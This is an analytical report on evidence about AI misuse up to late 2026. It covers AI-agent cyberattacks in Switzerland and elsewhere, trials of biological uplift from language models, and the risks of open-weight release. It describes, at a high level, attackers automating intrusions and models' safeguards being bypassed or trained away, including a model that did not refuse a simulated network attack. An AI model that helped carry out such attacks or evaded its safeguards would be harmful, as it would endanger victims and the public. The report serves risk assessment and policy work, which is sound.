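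Switzerland's figures for AI-agent attacks changed twice in just over a week. On November 24 the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported the country's first confirmed cases and said the attackers had got into the victims' systems in all of them. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, though without major disruption. By December 2 the total had risen to ten, but the number of successes had fallen to three, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026). Six of the ten attacks were on cantonal authorities, and only one of those succeeded.

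Schütz's agency did not explain why it first counted four successful attacks and then three, though it may have reclassified a case. That a government agency in direct contact with a handful of victims could not settle on a number within a week is a reason for caution about all larger tallies.

The University of Lugano, one of the Swiss victims, lost data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operational director told the broadcaster SRF that the attack appeared automated because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. An ordinary script can do that too, so this alone does not show that an AI agent was responsible.

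### The public ledger

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, built the *AI Hacking Incidents* ledger to find out how much attackers were using AI. The ledger draws on published reports and separates attacks in which AI only helped a person, for example by writing an email, from those in which AI carried out at least part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
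|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The ledger has some useful safeguards against exaggeration. It grades the evidence that attackers used AI as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. "Strong" means that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI, for example from the style of the code, without observing it directly. The ledger classes only 25 attacks as fully autonomous, 67 as partly autonomous and 197 as carried out by humans with AI assistance.

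The ledger counts reports, however, so its total can rise without any change in crime. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), Miessler acknowledges that it has definitely missed some attacks and got others wrong. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, and 31 are known only from incident databases. People submit reports to such databases voluntarily, so the sample is unrepresentative, as MIT notes of the AI Incident Database. A single announcement can also add several cases. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft together disclosed the use of ChatGPT by five state-linked groups, which account for five of that year's 27 entries.

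The ledger also does not measure code models. Judging by the entries' titles, all five attacks in 2023 and ten of the 27 in 2024 involved deepfakes or cloned voices. It therefore contains no 2023 case in which attackers relied on machine-written code, though many people had expected such attacks after ChatGPT's release. Some may have gone unnoticed, but anyone who expected a flood of AI-written malware in 2023 was too early.

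The share of attacks that AI carried out is more informative than the total. If the press and security companies had simply reported twice as many attacks of every kind, the total would have doubled and the share would have stayed the same. But selective reporting could still inflate the share, because an autonomous attack was newsworthy in 2026 and a phone call with a cloned voice hardly was. Suppose that in 2026 publishers had become three times as likely to report an attack if AI carried it out. The true share would then be about 21%, not far above the 16% recorded in 2025. Evidence from the British and Italian agencies, which could observe attacks directly, makes it unlikely that reporting explains the whole rise, though it may well explain some of it.

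### The case for the defenders

Anthropic argued for Project Glasswing on the grounds that a model able to find flaws can also repair them. Software makers have the source code, which attackers often lack, and can search it for flaws before they release the program. One repair also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to exploit the flaw again for each victim. If models eventually find most of the serious flaws in important software, attackers will have fewer left to use, and new programs may have fewer from the start.

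But after someone finds a flaw, a developer, often a volunteer, still has to write a fix, and then every user has to install it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and those in the campaign that Google described exploited the delay before victims updated. The Swiss agency now advises companies to install critical updates for systems exposed to the internet within 24 hours, a pace that many small firms can't sustain.

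Much of the damage in late 2026 came from basic security mistakes rather than the deep flaws that Mythos is so good at finding. The British agency's list of weaknesses included passwords left in shared code, unchanged default settings and systems with no login check. Better software will not protect an organisation that makes these mistakes. Agents could search for them for the owner, but NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, whereas a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could harm patients.

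Whether breaches rise or fall overall depends on both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. If automation triples the number of attempts, repairs have to cut the success rate by two-thirds to keep the number of breaches the same. Nobody has measured both quantities. Investigators can count some breaches, but they have no record of the attacks that repairs prevented. Estimates of total losses are too uncertain to show the net effect. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year and stresses that it is hard to estimate, so even a $20 billion change could go unnoticed.

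The available evidence suggests that AI caused more harm than it prevented in the autumn of 2026, at least for organisations with poor basic security. The British, Italian and Swiss reports all support this, and no comparable evidence shows a fall in successful attacks. The harm was not catastrophic, however. The Swiss attacks on infrastructure caused no major disruption, and Schütz does not expect an "apocalypse", though attacks are getting faster and more intense. The balance may shift towards defenders as they install the repairs, or further towards attackers as strong models become easier to download. However, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights in November.

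### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Codex does not materially lower the barrier to malware development (OpenAI, 2021) | Held only for the system judged | Tests against existing tools supported it, but by early 2025 later models were helping novices make malware |
| More powerful code models will bring further advances (OpenAI, 2021) | Held | Later models far surpassed the simple scanners that had beaten Codex |
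| Language models find flaws no better than existing tools do (DFRLab, 2024) | Held only for the systems judged | Mythos Preview found flaws that such tools had missed for years |
| No evidence that models can complete several phases of an attack unaided (DFRLab, 2024) | Held only for the systems judged | An agent did most of the work in an espionage campaign the next year |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years (UK NCSC, January 2024) | Unresolved | Bengio and colleagues still considered the overall effect uncertain in February 2026, and the marked rise came later |
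| Abilities like those of Mythos Preview will soon spread to less careful actors (Anthropic, April 2026) | Unresolved | Attackers have automated much of their work, but mostly against familiar weaknesses |

OpenAI's 2021 statement about malware was accurate for Codex, and OpenAI said plainly that it might not apply to stronger models. People kept using the statement despite that caveat. By December 2022 it was appearing in discussions of ChatGPT, and in March 2023 OpenAI closed its Codex service to most developers.

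If OpenAI's claim is read as applying to code models in general, it remained defensible through 2023, because the ledger lists no attack up to then that depended on machine-written code. It became doubtful in 2024, when security firms inferred in three of the ledger's cases that criminals had used a model to help write malicious software, though experienced criminals might have managed without one. By March 2025, a novice was using a model to build malware and someone else was selling ransomware they could not have coded themselves, so the general claim was false less than four years after OpenAI made the original one.

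## Biology: studies that found little uplift and forecasts that were soon overtaken

An attacker can run malicious code as soon as a model writes it, but biological advice has no effect until someone carries it out in a laboratory, where much goes wrong even for trained people. Most concern about AI and biology is therefore about whether a model could coach an untrained person through that work.

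In 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that the researchers did not randomly assign some groups to work without chatbots, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added to an ordinary web search. Two trials published in January 2024 made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Their results shaped opinion for the next year.

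### Two trials in January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The plans averaged 3.30 with a model and 3.52 without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023.

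A study of twelve teams can rule out only a large effect. Based on the published figures, the true effect of the models was probably between 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. An extra 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score to about 4.3, still far below the 7 that RAND counted as satisfactory. The exercise was therefore reasonable evidence that these models did not turn typical teams into competent planners, but it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It also revealed little about exceptional teams, and one such team would be enough for an attack.

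One of the two models refused so many questions that most of its teams went back to search engines. RAND was testing models with their safeguards in place, so the result might not apply to someone who had bypassed them. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not measured how far short the models fell. The people on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. An extra team of people skilled at bypassing safeguards scored highest, but the biological part of their plan came mainly from diligent reading of published research.

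OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had five hours to answer written questions about creating a biological threat, and the specialists who marked the answers did not know who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. The experts had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so these figures don't show that experts gain more than students from the same model.

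OpenAI made many comparisons, some of which would look impressive by luck, so it set a stricter threshold for statistical significance. None of the differences met it. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, because a single comparison needs no correction. The headline result therefore depended partly on this statistical choice. OpenAI described the benefit as "at most a mild uplift" and warned that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

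The participants also found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, but biological attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the past 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. If the information was already available and hardly anyone used it, something else probably stopped them, such as a lack of skill or laboratory access. Neither trial could test whether a model helps people overcome these obstacles, because both measured only what people wrote. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed to this gap later in 2024, when it joined OpenAI to study how models might help people who are not experts.

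### A forecast overtaken within months

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving problems that arise in virology experiments. For each question, people or models must identify every correct statement in a list, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. This helps to explain why virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. The leading model scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and Zhang and colleagues note that it did better than 94% of the virologists.

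For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute asked them when AI would reach a higher standard on this test, the score of the best of five teams of virologists. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

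The median expert also put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. In a separate scenario, in which AI let half of all non-experts make a virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% with tighter controls on models and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

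Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other advances in AI, because an expert who imagined AI matching the virologists by early 2026 was also imagining that AI had improved much faster than expected in other ways. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the risk rose fivefold in April 2025. Later in 2025 the institute asked a different group of 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. AI had by then passed the virologists' mark, yet the median answer was still 0.3%. The two groups may have held different views, but the second result is a reason to doubt that people change their estimates as much as they predict they will.

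### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic's early trials also found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a laboratory test with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The paper reports more uplift from the next generation of models, at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

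In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift trials contributed to this decision. Anthropic had not established that the model could give serious help to a would-be attacker with a basic technical education, but it could no longer rule this out. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. A positive result from so few people is as uncertain as a null one, so the uplift figure of 2.53 was a reason for caution but not a reliable measurement.

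In 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats (quoted by Righetti). In June, its executives told Axios that forthcoming models would reach the "High" level of risk under the company's safety rules (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. In July, OpenAI applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary.

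OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. This argument is strong when a single failure could kill many people and the safeguards impose fairly little burden. It is weaker if the safeguards obstruct legitimate medical research or don't work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. But only 11% of them had used Opus 4, so the figure mostly describes other models.

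Ruling out danger has since become harder. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic added that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next level of capability with current methods.

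### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public test of hands-on work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how Active Site, an American nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that stood in for building a virus. About half could use leading models with safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

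Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the main sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, had based the estimate of epidemic risk on a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates able to make a virus. The trial's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. This is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not cause a 10-point rise, at least on these tasks and within eight weeks.

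People with models did better on some other measures. On one basic laboratory task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. However, they devised this analysis after seeing the results. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial was too small to establish it.

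These results surprised most of the 77 forecasters in the second survey. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasters' predictions with the results.

| | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
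| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, but they implied that models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' predictions implied a doubling. The virologists may have overestimated novices more than AI, though there were only 17 of them. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

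### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

Zhang and colleagues measured a fourfold gain in accuracy at a computer, enough for novices with models to beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The laboratory result differed partly because a test question contains the facts needed to answer it. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe them to the model, and then carry out its advice by hand. Active Site's participants sent their models an average of 23 messages a day, and most uploaded photographs. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see how to do things.

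Even in tasks done on a computer, people did not make full use of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, evidently because the novices sometimes asked poor questions or ignored good answers.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined one task from Active Site's trial that required participants to choose materials before starting the hands-on part. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and a suitable method. Since only 12 people completed the task, the count of 56 had made poor laboratory work look like the reason nearly all the others failed.

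Among people who could have succeeded, the success rate was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). These 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so better advice would not necessarily have helped everyone as much. Of the 29, 17 still failed, so hands-on skill remained a serious obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect a repeat of the trial to show more uplift.

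### Which measure matters

People who trust laboratory trials more than written tests point out that an attacker has to succeed in the physical world. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* stresses that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. Performance on written questions has also misled experts, since most of the forecasters expected far more help from models than Active Site's novices received.

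Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think this view relies too heavily on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish basic techniques, which many students learn within weeks, from expert judgment, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills. If they are right, a null result from novices with eight weeks of practice offers little reassurance about a determined person who has a year to practise.

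Active Site's results support only part of this argument. More than half of the novices without models mastered one basic task, but over 90% of each group failed to finish the main sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide their work. A real attacker would have to arrange a laboratory and work in secret, but might also be more motivated, find skilled partners or keep trying for longer.

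The disagreement is largely about which skill holds attackers back. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment, an ability the Virology Capabilities Test partly measures, may replace some of the judgment that takes a scientist years to acquire. But it can't give someone the manual skill to carry out the experiment. Test results are therefore most worrying if the main obstacle is expert judgment, while laboratory trials are most reassuring if it is manual skill that takes more than a few weeks to learn.

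Newer tests suggest that models still lack some of the judgment that research requires. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. A one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. Some of the lost marks may be unfair, because a laboratory's decision isn't always the only sensible one. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) says that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments, and introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data.

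Automation could make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build and stock the laboratory, and to step in when some machines failed. Turner notes that the project does not show that novices could use such a laboratory for dangerous work. Most of the evidence so far concerns people who do the experiments themselves, so it could quickly become outdated if they no longer have to.

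There is still little evidence about how much the models of late 2026 help novices in a laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer Reflection asked novices to write a plan with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference. It did not compare Beam with the internet, so it could show only whether Beam helped novices more than an existing model did. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

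### A clear error and an open question

The forecast that AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030 was wrong by about five years or more. The experts who made it knew biology well, but they were predicting progress in computing. A government that relied on their dates would have planned to have its defences ready years after the capability arrived. Experts have not always underestimated AI, though. Later forecasts of laboratory success erred in the other direction, overestimating how much models' answers to difficult questions would help a beginner.

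Whether the models have added much risk of actual harm is unresolved. RAND and OpenAI fairly described the models they tested, but neither trial was large enough to exclude a moderate effect. Nobody had publicly linked an epidemic to help from an AI model by December 2026. Precautions at Anthropic and OpenAI can't fully explain the lack of a known case, because several developers had released downloadable models with similar biology scores. But such an epidemic would be unlikely in any given year even if the more worried experts are right. At an annual risk of 0.3%, the chance of two years without one is 99.4%, and at 1.5% it is still 97%. It would take nearly 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

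## Open weights: a judgment that cannot be taken back

Anthropic and OpenAI were able to tighten their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because their models ran on computers they controlled. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can then run the model without the developer's knowledge or permission.

Kapoor and colleagues list five things that open release changes. More people can get the model. They can modify it, for example by training it further on their own data, which can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They can run it privately, which is useful both to a hospital with confidential records and to a criminal. The developer can't see what they do with it. The developer also can't take it back, because deleting the original file doesn't delete the copies. A licence can forbid harmful uses but is hard to enforce.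 *Beyond the Binary* mentions an allegation that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

How privately someone can run an open-weight model depends partly on its size. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model with 860 million parameters, runs on a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion, so most users have to rent computers in a data centre. The hosting company could in principle look for abuse or respond to a takedown request, but a wealthy group could avoid this oversight by using its own hardware.

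Grok's sexual images showed that closed models are not safe by default. But xAI could change Grok within days, whereas the restrictions Stability AI introduced in November 2022 had no effect on the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had.

### From LLaMA to the NTIA report

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. By March somebody had leaked the weights. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the company's release strategy. In July Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for the public to download.

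Critics of open release expected criminals to use open models for disinformation, scams, sexual images and biological weapons. Supporters expected more research, more competition and closer outside scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides often disagreed because they were examining different parts of the problem. For example, one researcher rightly pointed out that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another rightly pointed out that the same information was already online.

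In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open model weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024. The report found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It set a demanding standard for marginal risk, under which risks had to exceed those from closed models, from other technology, and from open models already in circulation.

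NTIA's findings differed by type of harm. It judged that open models had increased the risk of sexual images of real people and of child abuse imagery, but it called the added risk in cybersecurity unclear. It stated that no current model, open or closed, helped more with biological and similar weapons than the internet did. The trials of January 2024 could not support so firm a claim, because they could rule out only a large effect. The order had defined the models of interest as those with at least 10 billion parameters, and no open image model was then that large. The clearest harm came from models outside that definition, although NTIA discussed them too.

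NTIA considered restricting, monitoring or simply promoting open weights, and chose monitoring. It advised the government not to restrict them "at this time" but to keep the option of doing so later. It also wanted officials to track how long open models took to match closed ones. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it. By then an American ban would have covered little of the field. Nine of the ten key open releases that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists from January 2025 to August 2026 came from Chinese companies.

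### One method, two verdicts

A February 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues is the best available test of how well people judged open models in advance. They applied the same six steps to two threats, reached opposite verdicts, and wrote down the assumptions behind each.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had free tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. Dark-web advertisements offered AI tools for the same job, but they knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a programmer who wants to fix it. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the same recently discovered flaw. Defenders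 could use either kind of model, and they had the advantage of full access to their own systems.

They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people, mainly because open models let non-experts depict a chosen person and users could easily get round any block.

| Assumption or premise in February 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software: defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Mostly held, since Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first |
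| Software: defenders will invest in using them | Held for large software makers, but many organisations still neglected basic security |
| Software: better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence | Gave way |
| Images: people will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have | Consistent with the growth of "nudify" services up to 2025 |
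| Images: developers of closed models can enforce limits | True, but xAI failed to do so |

### Closed models moved first

The failed assumption concerned the balance between attackers and defenders, and closed models were the main reason it failed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as producing some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The espionage and extortion campaigns of 2025 also used a closed model, Anthropic's Claude.

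Open models followed the same path some months later. Irregular, a security company, notes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of its tests of extended attacks. Closed models were the first to score above zero. Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long operations than earlier open models, but its search for new flaws did not lead to a confirmed security impact.

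The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks.

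In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

By October, however, an open model could do something useful to criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an experiment with Firefox, another browser. GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, and produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders' better access to AI does not help users who haven't received the fix.

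The judgment that open models added little risk of attackers discovering software flaws therefore held only for the systems it covered, Llama 2 and its contemporaries. Kapoor and colleagues limited it to the time of writing. Applying it to the open models of late 2026 would mean relying on an assumption that no longer held. There is still little public evidence that criminals use open models to discover new flaws, the specific threat the paper assessed. But the British cyber agency found that attackers were combining cheap open models with existing tools, which suggests that the wider risk has grown.

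The distinction between open and closed models also matters more than it did in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had doubted that a company could tell an attacker's request from a defender's. Anthropic addressed this in 2026 by checking who was asking and giving approved security professionals a model with fewer restrictions, but nobody can check who is using a downloaded copy.

The analysis was right about sexual images. NTIA reached the same conclusion five months later, and the services that followed confirmed it. But the analysis did not anticipate that one of the largest waves of these images would come from a closed model, Grok. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 had already hinted at this, since they too came from a closed model, as NTIA noted.

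### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. It had first estimated the worst a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the model in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, concluded that even the worst-case version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. They also compared it with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and found that it might add slightly to the biological help available from open models but would not substantially advance it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests.

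This was a much better basis for a release decision than testing the model only as published, with its refusals intact. But the comparison with other open models mainly covered biology. On two hacking tests reported by CAISI, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and 42.2%, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5% and 36.0%. gpt-oss may therefore have somewhat advanced what open models could do in cybersecurity, though GPT-5, a closed model from the same month, scored much higher, at 73.5% and 65.6%.

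The answer also depended on the release date. Kimi K2 had been public for only about a month when OpenAI released gpt-oss. A year earlier, no open model would have been comparable to gpt-oss, and the same test would have shown a large added risk.

### The lag

For models in general, Epoch AI found that the best open ones had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

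Such figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used different tests in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These estimates overlap, so it's unclear whether the gap is still closing. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. AISI warns that past lags do not predict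 when, or whether, open models will repeat closed models' jumps of April 2026.

The lag gives defenders the kind of head start that Project Glasswing was meant to use. In effect, the industry has an unplanned staged release, and its length depends on how fast the makers of open models work.

### Moonshot's cut

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the decision came amid growing fears that more autonomous AI would intensify hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

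| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 percentage points from one Kimi model to the next. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because hacking depends largely on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company reported that K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

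Leaving the material out of training was still worth doing, because it is one of the few protections that survive the release of a model's weights. Somebody could train the material back in, but that takes data, money and skill, and many would-be attackers lack at least one of them. The larger weakness is that Moonshot acted alone, so an attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead, which scored higher on the same test. By the same comparison, K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download, with or without the cuts.

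### What openness is good for

Mozilla's report opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis, even without a phone signal. Neither the broadcaster nor the farmers could have rented what they needed from a large company.

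Open weights also let researchers study a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments, which is hard to do once a company retires a closed model. AISI does some of its safety research on open weights. Security firms can adapt a model to detect intrusions without sending their clients' data to anyone else. Wider access gives more people a say in what a model should and shouldn't do, which the developer of a closed model decides alone.

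Permanence is one of the benefits of open weights. It prevents a developer from correcting a mistake, but it also protects everyone who relies on the model for good reasons. A hospital that builds a service on an open model, for example, knows that nobody can alter the model, raise its price or switch it off.

The economic value is harder to establish. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open AI models, so it argued by analogy with open-source software. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that open models do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing power.

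These benefits don't all depend on publishing the most capable models. The cassava tool fits on a phone, and much academic work can use a year-old model. A rule that delayed only the strongest models would preserve most of the benefits. It would do more harm in cybersecurity, where a defender with a weak model is at a disadvantage, and to firms that compete directly with the leading laboratories. Competition and cyber defence are therefore the best arguments for openness at the frontier, and the examples from farming and minority languages add little.

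### Were the early warnings exaggerated?

Supporters of open models often point out that the disasters predicted in 2023 did not occur, and the warnings about LLaMA in particular were indeed a false alarm. The surge of misinformation that several news outlets feared never came, nobody has traced serious large-scale harm to the leaked model, and much better models are now free.

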